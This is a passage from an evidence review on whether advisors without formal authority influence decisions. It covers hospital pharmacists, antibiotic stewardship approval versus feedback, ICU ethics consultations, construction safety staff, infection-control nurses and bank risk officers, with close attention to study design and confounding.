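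In *The impact of a Post-Take Ward Round Pharmacist on the Risk Score*, Bullock, Donovan and colleagues (2020) compared pharmacists' recommendations at a Brisbane hospital on the round when senior physicians first see new patients with those made later on the wards. In *Positive evidence for clinical pharmacist interventions during interdisciplinary rounding*, Stuhec and Tement (2021) compared rounds at a Slovenian psychiatric hospital with their own earlier studies, in which general practitioners accepted or rejected a pharmacist's review of their patients' drugs.

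| Place | Accepted in person or on the round | Accepted otherwise | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 89% | 65% | The written advice came in an earlier period |
| France | 89% (1,633 of 1,834) | 71% (782 of 1,096) | The mix of wards and patients |
| Brisbane | 93% (264 of 285) | 69% (116 of 168) | More senior pharmacists and physicians on the round |
| Slovenia | 94% (295 of 315) | 49% and 43% | General practitioners instead of psychiatrists, and patients outside the hospital |

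The largest gap in acceptance rates is the least informative about the effect of joining ward rounds. In an earlier study of a Slovenian psychiatric hospital, physicians accepted 88% of a drug review service's recommendations. By that comparison, joining the round added about six percentage points, and most of the remaining gap is between hospitals and general practice. Only 70.5% of the recommendations from the Slovenian rounds were still in force three months after the patients went home.

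The Brisbane gap also overstates the effect of the pharmacist's presence. The count for the round covers everything the team discussed about drugs, including the physicians' own proposals. In weeks without a pharmacist, the hospital still carried out 167 of 216 such proposals, or 77%. The amount of discussion changed more, with drug recommendations on the round rising from 249 to 352 when a pharmacist attended. In the French hospital, acceptance on the wards ranged from 67% in acute geriatrics to 98% in hematology, a wider gap than the one between the wards and the pharmacy.

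The Taiwanese comparison, within a single hospital, is the cleanest of the four, although physicians may have grown used to the pharmacists by the later period. However, some evidence suggests that face-to-face conversation may matter less than whether the advice reaches the prescriber in time. Obed-Arthur and colleagues also describe a Chinese study by Xu and colleagues, in which pharmacists replaced spoken recommendations with electronic reminders to the prescriber. Patients then spent less time on intravenous antibiotics (10.75 days instead of 12.05) and went home sooner. In *Patient and hospital staff perspectives on introducing pharmacist-led medication reviews*, a small pilot on an orthopedic ward, nine of ten physicians said they used the pharmacist's written notes at least to some extent, but only four said the same of spoken advice.

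Physicians also do not always accept a pharmacist's advice. In *Clinical pharmacists and drug-related problem management in a South African hospital*, physicians accepted 22.7% of the recommendations a clinical pharmacist made after reviewing patients' files. They corrected none of the 33 prescriptions the pharmacist had flagged for missing information, such as a dose or a start date.

The acceptance rate also depends on who starts the conversation. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Practice model of unit-based clinical pharmacists' individualized daily antimicrobial use density monitoring*, studied a pharmacist in a 12-bed intensive care unit in Guangxi, China. Physicians accepted 525 of the 581 recommendations (90.4%) that the pharmacist raised on rounds, and all 94 that the pharmacist gave when a physician or nurse called or messaged. Requested advice is a selected sample, because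 people who ask for it already suspect a problem. A service that only answered questions, as many clinical ethics services do, could report perfect acceptance without ever advising on the orders that physicians felt sure about.

On the Guangxi rounds, physicians accepted advice less often when following it meant giving up more. They accepted 93% of suggestions about doses, 82% of suggestions to switch to a narrower antibiotic, and 79% of suggestions to stop a drug or shorten its course. Huang and colleagues warn that the high overall rate mostly reflects technical advice, on which pharmacists are the acknowledged experts, and does not show that the treatment worked better.

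### Approval before prescribing or feedback afterwards

Antibiotics provide the best test of whether a pharmacist needs more authority than the right to give advice. Heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, so many hospitals run antibiotic stewardship programs to limit it. Some programs require sign-off in advance. *State of the Art of Antimicrobial and Diagnostic Stewardship in Pediatric Setting* explains that the pharmacy in these programs releases a restricted drug only after a pharmacist or a stewardship physician agrees. Other programs let physicians start the drug, and a reviewer recommends changes later, often after two or three days. The physicians may refuse those changes. Comparing the two kinds of program doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because they also differ in when the advice arrives.

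Early studies had conflicting results on whether approval or feedback led to less antibiotic use. Mehta and colleagues (2014) found that antibiotic use rose month after month and patients stayed longer after the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania replaced approval with feedback for three antibiotics. Tamma and colleagues (2017) assigned two medical teams to approval and two to feedback for four months, then swapped them. Patients had a median of 8 days of antibiotic therapy under approval and 6 under feedback.

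Tamma and colleagues also recorded how often treatment broke the hospital's guidelines, which helps to explain the clash:

| | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before prescribing | 34% | 41% |
| Feedback afterwards | 57% | 36% |

Requiring approval improved first orders, but later treatment followed the guidelines less closely, while feedback improved treatment that had started badly. Sign-off gives an advisor control only over the first order, which must be judged before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. For many of these patients, advice was more useful later, when the reviewer often had that result.

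Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, tried to repeat the comparison in four North Carolina hospitals. The hospitals would not adopt strict approval, mainly because their leaders believed physicians did not want restrictions, so the researchers used a weaker rule that let physicians give the first dose before a pharmacist reviewed the order. Physicians fully or partly followed the pharmacist's recommendations in 79% of cases under this rule, compared with 69% when pharmacists gave feedback later. But total antibiotic use fell only with later feedback, by about 40 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days compared with the same months a year earlier.

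Early reviews had the higher acceptance rate but the smaller effect. Pharmacists who reviewed orders early mostly suggested a different dose, which is easy to accept and leaves the patient on the drug. Pharmacists who reviewed them after about three days more often suggested a narrower antibiotic or none, and judged 41% of the prescriptions inappropriate, compared with 20% at the early review.

Physicians could also get around the pharmacist. In Anderson and colleagues' survey, 25 of 80 clinicians admitted choosing an antibiotic outside the program at least once to avoid the conversation. They did so under feedback as well as under the modified approval rule, so even an advisor who can't block a prescription can lead clinicians to make choices the advisor doesn't review.

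During a nationwide medical strike in 2024, a hospital in Seoul suspended its approval requirement for carbapenems, a group of powerful broad-spectrum antibiotics, and their use rose. The hospital then replaced the requirement with feedback, as Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effectiveness of Augmented Prospective Audit and Feedback in Reducing Carbapenem Use*. At first, physicians who did not follow the initial advice stopped or changed the drug within a week in 6 of 24 cases. After reviewers began joining ward rounds and repeating the advice, physicians did so in 31 of 53 cases. Carbapenem use also fell, but the hospital had tracked the new arrangement for only three months.

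By contrast, *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) found no significant rise in the use of restricted antibiotics after Calgary hospitals stopped requiring prior approval. The study compared Calgary with Edmonton, which had never required it. When pharmacists later reviewed 133 patients on these drugs, they saw a reason to intervene in only 13, and infection specialists were already following many of the others. Requiring approval adds little where physicians already consult the people who would grant it.

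The broadest evidence comes from a 2017 Cochrane review led by Peter Davey, which covered 221 studies of ways to improve antibiotic prescribing in hospitals. It divided them into restriction (rules that limit what physicians can prescribe) and enablement (advice and feedback). Both improved prescribing, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antibiotic policies reduce unnecessary use in hospitals and cut lengths of stays* reports that restriction worked better when hospitals added enablement. According to *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients*, the programs shortened treatment from an average of eleven days by about two days, and the death rate was 11% with or without them. The reviewers warned that restriction can delay necessary treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and the teams they advise.

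Many hospitals combine approval and feedback. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* surveyed US children's programs and found that three relied mainly on approval, 32 mainly on feedback and 25 on both. Even among the 32, 86% required approval for carbapenems. Hospitals seem to require approval for the few drugs where a wrong first order matters most, and to rely on persuasion for the rest.

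### Why physicians listen without being made to

Physicians can check many of a pharmacist's objections against a blood test or a dosing table instead of taking them on trust. Agreement drops where the evidence leaves room for judgment. In the Amsterdam adult unit, physicians agreed with at least 60% of recommendations of almost every type, but with only 45% of those about drug choice. In one case, the pharmacist wanted to continue a patient's cholesterol drug during intensive care, and the physicians refused because they thought the evidence was too weak.

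Frequent contact also helps, because physicians who see a pharmacist every morning soon learn how often the pharmacist is right, and the pharmacist hears why physicians reject advice. In the pediatric study, physicians acted on 63% of recommendations within 24 hours, considered but rejected 28% for a reason such as a change in the patient's condition, and did not respond to the remaining 9%.

Pharmacists and physicians also have nearly the same goal, the patient's recovery, and correcting a dose takes the physician almost no effort. Physicians may not see that the goal is shared until they work with pharmacists. Helen Waldren, of the foundation that partly funded the Boston study, described an impression among medical staff that pharmacists cared mainly about cost. In antibiotic stewardship the goals do differ, because the reviewer must also consider future patients who may catch resistant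 bacteria, while the physician fears undertreating the current one. That may be why acceptance of stewardship advice in Calgary and North Carolina was closer to 70% than to the 99% in Boston.

No study varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation rests on comparisons between hospitals that differ in many ways. The South African case shows that a checkable error isn't enough to make physicians act, as physicians there ignored even missing doses. Some pharmacists have more power than their title suggests. The pharmacist in Guangxi helped approve the most tightly restricted antibiotics, and Huang and colleagues suspect that physicians accepted the pharmacist's advice more readily because both answered to the same department leadership.

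## Clinical ethicists in intensive care

Clinical ethicists advise on questions that no test can settle, whereas a pharmacist who objects to a dose can usually point to a blood test. In intensive care, the question is often whether to go on treating a patient who will probably die. Ethicists also advise more than one decision-maker. The treating physician decides which treatments to offer, but many of these patients are too ill to speak for themselves, so a relative or other surrogate decides for them and may disagree with the physician.

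### How a consultation starts and what happens in it

*Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a Cochrane review by Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), describes four steps that ethics consultations generally share. Someone describes the case, the participants identify the conflict and discuss the values at stake, and the discussion ends in a recommendation. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the largest trial, reports that the trial's ethicists explained the issues in plain language, drawing on hospital policy, statutes and court decisions. They covered the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes and the quality of life the patient could expect. If the parties agreed, the ethicist helped them carry out the agreement. If not, the ethicist looked for ways to settle the matter.

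Ethicists usually have no authority beyond speaking. In that trial they even needed the treating physician's consent before they could begin.

An ethics consultation can start in four ways. In many hospitals, someone has to request it. At Mount Sinai, any health care professional can do so, including nurses and social workers, according to the hospital's *Clinical Ethics Consult Services* page. A hospital can also offer a consultation whenever staff notice a dispute, or send an ethicist to every patient who passes some threshold, such as five days in intensive care. Finally, hospital policy can require a consultation before certain decisions.

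Requests for ethics consultation are rare. The national survey *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022) estimated that US hospitals hold about 68,000 case consultations a year, but the median hospital holds three. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, recorded 62 requests in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan. Attending physicians made 14 of the 37 requests that involved a disagreement between staff and family, but only 3 of the 16 that involved a disagreement among the staff. Nurses made the others. A service that relied on physicians' requests would therefore hear about few cases in which their colleagues object.

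### Trials in patients whose treatment was in dispute

In the largest trial, published in 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues randomly assigned 551 intensive care patients at seven US hospitals to an offer of ethics consultation or to usual care. Nurses identified patients whose treatment was in dispute or soon would be. In some cases, a family wanted everything done and a member of the team thought further care was futile. In others, relatives disagreed about who should speak for the patient.

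Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports that, among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent 2.95 fewer days there (8.66 versus 11.62), 1.44 fewer days in intensive care (6.42 versus 7.86) and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that outcomes for survivors did not change.

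The trial probably understates the effect of receiving a consultation. Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group (76%) received one, and so did 77 of the 273 in usual care (28%), because staff there could still ask for one. If the consultations alone caused the difference between the groups, the effect of each would be about twice as large as the published figures. But those figures are uncertain. The difference in days in intensive care was significant in the trial's own test (P = 0.03), but Schildmann and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval that runs from 3.38 fewer days to 0.50 more.

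Comparing only the patients who died creates another difficulty, because random assignment made the two whole groups comparable but not necessarily the deaths within them. If consultations led some families to stop treatment for patients who would otherwise have gone home, those patients would count among the deaths only in the consultation group, and their early deaths would lower its average stay. In the consultation group 63% died, compared with 58% in usual care, a difference of about 14 deaths. But even if consultations caused all 14 and each patient died almost at once, the average intensive care stay would have fallen by only about 0.6 days, which is less than half of the 1.44-day reduction.

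An earlier trial by Schneiderman's group, with 70 patients in one hospital, found nine fewer intensive care days among those who died. The effect shrank to 1.44 days in the larger trial, as often happens when researchers repeat a small, promising study with more patients.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned patients to receive an ethics consultation (33 patients) or not (29) after a physician or nurse had requested one. Family and staff reached a consensus on the goal of care for 85% of the consultation group and 24% of the others. However, consensus under usual care meant that family and staff agreed on some option, while in the consultation group it meant that they followed any of the options the ethicist had suggested. The 85% is therefore close to an acceptance rate for the ethicist's suggestions.

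In the Taiwan trial, the median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 days with usual care. The median stay after the conflict arose was 7 days with consultation and 21 with usual care. Medians can't be subtracted exactly, but most of the 45-day difference must have come before the conflict, when consultation could not have affected it. The trial was small, and chance had probably put more long-stay patients in the usual-care group. The 14-day difference after the conflict is better evidence of an effect, though the imbalance makes that less certain too.

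### An ethicist for every long-stay patient

Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested whether it helps to involve an ethicist before anyone has noticed a dispute. From 2007 to 2010, they randomly assigned 384 patients who had been in a San Francisco intensive care unit for at least five days. An ethicist visited every patient in one group, assessed their condition and their family's values, looked for open or hidden conflicts, and followed them until discharge. If a conflict escalated, the ethicist could convene the hospital's ethics committee. *Do we understand the intervention?* describes this ethicist as actively involved in daily care, which makes the role closer to that of an embedded advisor than to that of an on-call consultant.

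The ethicist made no measurable difference. Patients who died had spent 11 days in intensive care in both groups, and 23 days in hospital with the ethicist compared with 21 without. Time on a ventilator, cost (about $167,000 and $165,000) and satisfaction also did not differ significantly. Schneiderman was one of the researchers, so hostility to ethics consultation is unlikely to explain the result.

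| Trial | What started the consultation | Patients | Died (consultation, usual care) | Difference in intensive care stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | Nurses noticed a conflict | 70 | 60%, 60% | 9 days shorter among those who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | Nurses noticed a conflict | 551 | 63%, 58% | 1.44 days shorter among those who died |
| Andereck and colleagues | Five days in intensive care | 384 | 32%, 25% | None among those who died |
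| Chen and colleagues | A physician or nurse asked | 62 | 79%, 72% | 13 days shorter among all patients |

Ethicists may change decisions when they join a live dispute but not when they are simply present. This is plausible because a family and a physician who disagree have a decision to make and want help with it, while an ethicist has nothing to change if nobody questions a patient's treatment. *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'* describes a Japanese ethics team's monthly visits to hospital departments to ask about ethical concerns. At first, staff commonly answered "nothing in particular". Schildmann and colleagues suggest that the different starting points may explain why the US trials disagree.

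However, the trials are too weak to establish this. Andereck and colleagues' result is based on 108 deaths, compared with 329 in the 2003 trial. If stays varied as much in San Francisco as Schildmann and colleagues estimate for the earlier trial, the margin of error for the difference in intensive care days was about 3.4 days either way, so the finding of no difference is compatible with a reduction of 1.44 days. If only a third of the patients had a dispute, and the ethicist shortened each of their stays by 1.44 days, the average reduction would be about half a day, which no trial of this size could detect.

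The patients also differed, since far fewer died in San Francisco, and the two trials took place years apart. A direct comparison would require randomly assigning similar patients to routine visits or to consultation when a dispute arises, and none of these trials did that. Reviewers also disagree on how to classify the trials. Schildmann and colleagues put both large trials in the same category, "proactive" consultation, while Bibas, Peretz-Larochelle and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, separate selective from routine ethics consultation and describe their results as similar.

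One older study points the other way. In Richmond, Virginia, Dowdy and colleagues (1998) had ethicists step in for patients who had spent more than four days on a ventilator, whether or not anyone had reported a conflict. According to *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), these patients' predicted intensive care stay was six days shorter than in the two comparison groups. But the intensive care physician Gordon Rubenfeld, in *Ethics Consults* (1998), judged the design too flawed to support conclusions about the effect. The researchers had picked comparison patients from discharge records, but intervention patients at the bedside with a physician's consent. Hospital stays were also getting shorter everywhere at the time. *LOS decreases after ethics program begun* (1998) reports a 46% drop in the length of surgical intensive care stays among patients who died at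 a Boston hospital that began ethics grand rounds in those years, but it had no control group.

Rubenfeld was more interested in what the Richmond ethicists had done. They got the staff to talk to one another, but gave no legal information, made no predictions and did not meet families. A consultation may therefore work because somebody organizes a conversation, whatever that person knows about ethics. Bibas and colleagues pooled trials of many ways to help surrogates decide, including ethicists, trained nurses, leaflets and palliative care teams. Intensive care stays were about two days shorter among patients who died, and overall mortality was unchanged.

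*Clinical outcomes of a joint ICU and palliative care multidisciplinary rounding model* examines the routine presence of palliative care specialists, a parallel case to clinical ethicists. When the specialists joined rounds for a whole intensive care unit, the median stay was 3.7 days instead of 3.9, a difference the paper calls arguably not clinically significant. The study was retrospective, so it only weakly supports the idea that routine presence achieves little.

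The pooled estimates for ethics consultation are more favorable than the trial results. *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 16 studies and found that intensive care stays were 4.65 days shorter with consultation. The odds of reaching consensus were 4.09 times higher, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 16.55. If 24% of cases reach consensus without an ethicist, as in Taiwan, that interval means that between 24% and 84% would do so with one. Schildmann and colleagues, who included only the four randomized trials in the table, rated the certainty of every result as very low.

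Newer trials have not settled the matter. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials up to March 2025, and the only ethics consultation trials it included are the two large ones already described. *Effects of ethics communication in health care* randomized nine hospital wards in 2021, but it tested group discussions among staff. It measured the staff's moral distress and the ethical climate, so it can't show whether anybody treated a patient differently.

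### Whether less treatment means a better decision

The US trials call life-sustaining treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient died in hospital. The argument for this measure is that the treatment did not save the patient and may have prolonged suffering. But nobody knew at the time which patients would die. Schildmann and colleagues point out that some of the treatment was probably beneficial, because it matched what the patient wanted. Uday Nanavaty, the physician who commented on the 2003 trial for Relias Media, quotes a dying young woman's mother: "We know she is dying. What is the hurry to withdraw care?" An ethicist who persuaded a reluctant team to respect a patient's wish for every possible treatment would count as a failure on this measure if the patient died.

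The measure also depends on mortality staying the same. When Schildmann and colleagues pooled all four trials, patients in the consultation groups were 10% more likely to die in hospital, with a confidence interval from 1% less likely to 23% more likely. This could be chance or a real effect. Higher mortality would not necessarily count against the ethicists, because some patients prefer to die without intensive treatment. Researchers would need to know what the patients wanted to judge whether any extra deaths resulted from good or bad decisions, but none of the trials compared treatment with patients' documented wishes.

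Wang and colleagues' review gives another reason for caution. It covered 15 trials, most of which tested something other than ethics consultation, and found slightly shorter intensive care stays among patients who died but no change in the rated quality of decisions. Days in intensive care can still help show whether an advisor had influence, since a change in treatment reflects a change in what someone decided, but they can't show whether the new decision was better.

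### What satisfaction measures

AHRQ reports that 87% of the physicians, nurses, patients and surrogates asked about the 2003 trial found the consultations helpful in addressing treatment conflicts. The figure shows that people valued the consultations, but it has no comparison group, because patients and staff who had no consultation could not rate one. It also combines groups whose views differed. Schildmann and colleagues report that 81% of the staff agreed with the decision reached, compared with 72% of the families, and that more than a quarter of each group found the consultation stressful.

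In San Francisco, the researchers asked staff, patients and families about care in general. Among staff, 86% gave a high rating when an ethicist was involved and 81% when one was not. Among patients and families, 75% gave a high rating with an ethicist and 84% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Schildmann and colleagues raise the possibility that a service run by the hospital may lean toward satisfying its staff.

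Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of influence. Chen and colleagues note that a physician may be pleased because the ethicist adopted the physician's own suggestion. That physician would have made the same decision alone. A skillful consultation may also lead to a decision that the family did not want and leave them unhappy. The rates at which physicians accept pharmacists' recommendations have the same weakness.

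An ethics service that depends on requests has a further reason to please the people who make them. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a staff survey at a US academic hospital, found that some clinicians would not call the ethicists again, partly because they disagreed with the recommendations. An ethicist who often tells physicians they are wrong may receive fewer requests, much as the safety advisor in Morris's model loses the manager's trust by giving warnings. Ellen Fox, a consultant on ethics services, warns in Relias Media's *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent* that too much attention to requesters' satisfaction creates perverse incentives that can lower quality elsewhere.

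Most of the literature nevertheless reports satisfaction, because it is easy to measure. According to the systematic review *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, most findings concern users' perceptions, and in some studies the committee's own members rated its impact. Bell and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed used validated tools. The share of US hospitals that formally evaluate their ethics consultation service fell from 28% in 2000 to 19% in the 2022 survey.

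### When the hospital requires a consultation

When a hospital makes ethics consultation mandatory for certain cases, physicians can't avoid the ethicist by not asking for one. For *Policies for Mandatory Ethics Consultations at U.S. Academic Teaching Hospitals*, Neal, Pearlman and colleagues (2020) contacted the main hospitals of the 50 top-ranked US research medical schools. Of the 36 that took part, 18 had at least one mandatory policy, and 12 of those had a written one. These policies require a consultation but not the ethicist's approval. The most common triggers were a family's request for treatment that staff considered inappropriate and decisions for patients who could not decide and had nobody to speak for them.

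In 2013, a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, began requiring an ethics consultation whenever a patient, relative or clinician asked to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, followed 1,150 such patients until 2020. The consultation team could not overrule the family's decision, but it could turn to lawyers or the ethics committee if a decision clearly broke legal or ethical standards. Taiwanese law requires two specialists to judge whether a patient is terminally ill. The team's leader, a trauma surgeon trained in bioethics, sometimes acted as the second, which gave the team something close to sign-off in those cases.

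For patients with neurological conditions, the average hospital stay fell from 30.1 days in 2013–2014 to 23.0 in 2018–2020. The time from admission to intensive care until the consultation fell by 4.9 days, and the time from the consultation until withdrawal fell by 2.4. So about two thirds of the shortening came before the ethics team was involved. Clinicians may have learned to raise the question of withdrawal earlier because they knew a consultation would follow (an anticipation effect). They may also have changed for unrelated reasons, since Taiwan amended its law on end-of-life care the year the policy began.

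Lin and colleagues credit the policy with these improvements but acknowledge that they had no control group. Every patient in the study had a consultation, so the figures only compare early consultations with later ones. Conflicts between families and staff also fell, from 59% to 40% of neurological cases and from 45% to 31% of the others. But the ethics team itself recorded which cases involved a conflict. It also saw more patients each year, so some of the decline may reflect a growing number of easy cases.

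## Statistical comparisons of organizations with and without advisors

A hospital ward produces new drug orders every day, but a single building firm has few serious accidents in a year, and a bank may go decades without a ruinous loss. Researchers therefore compare many organizations to learn whether advisors prevent such harm. Confounding is a constant problem because advisors are not assigned at random, and both careful and dangerous firms hire safety staff.

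### Safety staff and accident rates

Borys, in *The Value Proposition for the Occupational Safety and Health Professional*, reviewed 58 papers for evidence that safety professionals reduce accidents, and rated the evidence as strong in only two. An international network of safety practitioners' organizations commissioned the review and probably hoped for stronger evidence. Even the "strong" rating is generous, because the studies fell well short of the usual standards for medical evidence and Borys devised a separate scale for them. The studies Borys considers the best designed are in the second tier because they treated safety staff as one factor among many.

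*Superior safety performance* (Cameron, Hare and Duff, 2007), one of the two top-rated papers, compared 101 building contractors in the UK. It was funded by the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, the safety profession's own body. The table gives the average number of accidents per 100,000 site workers per year, counting only those that must be reported by law, with the number of firms in brackets.

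| Source of safety advice | All firms | Firms with turnover under £25 million |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff only | 1,274 (68) | 2,127 (21) |
| In-house staff and consultants | 1,623 (20) | 1,905 (9) |
| Consultants only | 3,168 (13) | 3,591 (10) |

Across all firms, the accident rate was 60% lower at those with only in-house staff than at those with only consultants. But large contractors have fewer accidents per worker, and ten of the 13 firms that relied on consultants were small. If every firm had had the average rate for its size, the firms with in-house staff would have averaged about 1,440 accidents and those with consultants about 2,170, so size alone could produce roughly two fifths of the gap. Among the small firms, the rate was still 41% lower with in-house staff, but with so few small firms, the differences in the last column could be due to chance (P = 0.15).

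Cameron and colleagues also asked what the safety staff were allowed to do. The average accident rate was 745 in the 28 firms where at least one of them could give orders, 61% lower than the 1,909 in the 73 firms where they could only advise. This is the most direct statistical evidence that authority matters, although someone who gives orders is no longer purely an advisor. Every safety officer who could give orders also held a senior post, so the data can't separate the effect of that power from the effects of rank or access to senior managers.

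The comparisons also cannot separate the effect of advisors from the firm's general attitude to safety. Firms that offered incentives for good safety performance had a rate of 812, compared with 2,194 for firms that did not. Firms whose clients audited their safety had a rate of 721, compared with 1,982 where clients took no interest. A firm that takes safety seriously, or whose clients require it to, probably does several of these things at once. Cameron and colleagues wanted to control for all of them but had too few firms.

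Cameron and colleagues found no correlation between the number of safety staff per worker and the accident rate. They found a weak correlation (−0.25) when they weighted each staff member by the typical salary for their qualifications and experience, then divided the total by the firm's turnover. One well-qualified person may achieve more than several junior ones, or firms that pay for qualifications may be more careful in general.

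Contractors who had a safety manager on site more often also reported fewer injuries and illnesses in a US survey by Abudayyeh and colleagues, which Cameron and colleagues summarize. The median was 2.0 per 100 workers where a manager was always on site, 4.3 where one came occasionally and 7.6 where one never did. But site size may explain some of the difference, because large sites tend to be safer and are also the ones that can afford a full-time safety manager.

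The other paper in Borys's top tier is an unpublished master's thesis by Rebbitt (2012), which compared the number of safety staff with the death rate in the construction industries of the US, the UK and Canada. Rebbitt used deaths because firms report injuries unreliably. Death rates were lower where there were more fully qualified safety professionals, but the number of less qualified safety practitioners was unrelated to the death rate. Comparisons between countries are even more prone to confounding than comparisons between firms, because laws, inspectors and kinds of building work also differ.

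A matched-pair design removes some of these differences. The researcher compares two companies that are similar in characteristics such as industry and size, one with a high accident rate and one with a low rate, and looks for other differences between them. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ran a series of such studies in the 1970s. According to Borys, the safety officer's rank and stature was one of the signs of management commitment associated with low accident rates. Matching does not control for the commitment itself, though. A chief executive who cares about safety may both promote the safety officer and insist on safe working, and the promotion itself might not reduce accidents. A company could also reward its safety officer with higher rank because its safety record was already good.

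One of the older studies behind that series looked at 12 coal mines that had won awards for reducing injuries. In these mines, the safety officers talked daily with supervisors and workers and reported directly to the mine manager. The study didn't include mines without awards, so it can't show whether their safety officers did the same.

In the Netherlands, Hale and colleagues (2010) studied 17 safety projects at 29 companies before and after the projects began. Projects were five times more likely to fail if neither the safety professional nor a top manager was driving them. This is evidence about having an energetic safety professional rather than simply employing one, since a company could employ one and still have nobody driving the project. It is also easier to see a safety professional as energetic when the project is going well.

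Some comparisons found no benefit. In 62 US hospitals, Vredenburgh (2002) found that having a safety professional made no difference to injury rates, but still suggested that hospitals should give the job management rank. In a UK study, Smith and Wadsworth (2009) found that companies with more competent safety advice had worse safety performance. They suggested that high-risk industries are more likely to employ highly qualified advisors. This confounding could hide a real benefit in null results like the one from the hospitals, whereas careful firms' tendency to hire advisors could exaggerate the benefit in the 60% figures from UK construction.

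### Infection-control nurses

Hospitals provide a better comparison. An infection-control nurse looks for infections that patients catch in hospital, works out how they spread, and advises staff on preventing them. In the 1970s, the US Centers for Disease Control ran the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) to test whether this work prevents infections. Robert Haley and colleagues reported the results in 1985. Trained reviewers read the records of patients treated in 1970 and in 1975–76 at a random sample of 338 US hospitals. Many hospitals had set up infection-control programs in between, so the researchers could compare the change in each hospital's infection rate with the strength of its program.

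The programs that worked best had four components: organized surveillance and control, a trained infection-control physician, at least one infection-control nurse per 250 beds, and a system for telling surgeons their own infection rates. Haley and colleagues estimated that a program with all four cut infections by 32%. In hospitals without an effective program, infections rose by 18% over the same years. A hospital whose rate stayed level had therefore probably prevented some infections, although a before-and-after comparison would have shown no benefit.

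Outside reviewers matter because part of the nurse's job is to find infections, so a hospital that relied on its own counts could easily have recorded more infections after hiring a nurse, even if fewer patients fell ill. Following the same hospitals over time also removes any difference between them that stayed constant, such as a long tradition of careful nursing, but not the effects of other changes made alongside the program. A hospital with ambitious new management might have hired the nurse, replaced old equipment and retrained its surgeons in the same year, and the statistical adjustments could account only for what the researchers had measured.

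SENIC tested a package of measures, so the 32% reduction in infections cannot be credited to the nurse alone. Although the package gave the nurse no power over surgeons, it gave surgeons the infection rate among their own patients, which is harder to dismiss than general advice to be more careful.

### The rank and pay of bank risk officers

A chief risk officer monitors the risks a bank takes across all its businesses. Traders and executives earn bonuses in good years, so they can gain from bets that usually make a little money and occasionally lose a lot. A risk officer is supposed to notice and restrain such bets, but may lack the standing to do so.

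Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured that standing at 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used public filings to score each company on six items for each year from 1994 to 2009. The last column shows the average across all companies and years.

| Item | Score | Average |
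|---|---|---|
| The company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | Yes or no | 81% yes |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | Yes or no | 40% yes |
| The risk officer is one of the five highest-paid executives | Yes or no | 21% yes |
| The risk officer's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | Ratio | 31% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | Yes or no | 31% yes |
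| The risk committee meets more often than the average committee | Yes or no | 44% yes |

They then combined the six scores into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the items vary together, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

The pay item is weaker than it looks because most of the figures are estimates. Companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and in about four fifths of cases the risk officer was not among them. In those cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. If there was no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay or, if that was not available, a similar estimate. They argue that these assumptions make it harder to find an effect, because the real pay was probably lower.

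Their main measure of risk is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average company's tail risk was 4.7%. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. The pattern held when the researchers added ten investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns.

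It is less clear which decisions the risk officers changed. Companies with stronger risk management seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest companies holding disproportionately many of these securities.

Ellul and Yerramilli discuss confounding in both directions. Under what they call the business model channel, a cautious bank both takes fewer risks and respects its risk officer. Under the hedging channel, a bank that plans to take large risks builds a strong risk department to manage them. They found signs of both. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives trading operations scored higher on the risk management index, as the hedging explanation predicts. But if banks built up risk management in response to danger,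 those that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis should have strengthened it the most afterward. They did not strengthen it more than other banks did, and their risk management was still weaker in the following years.

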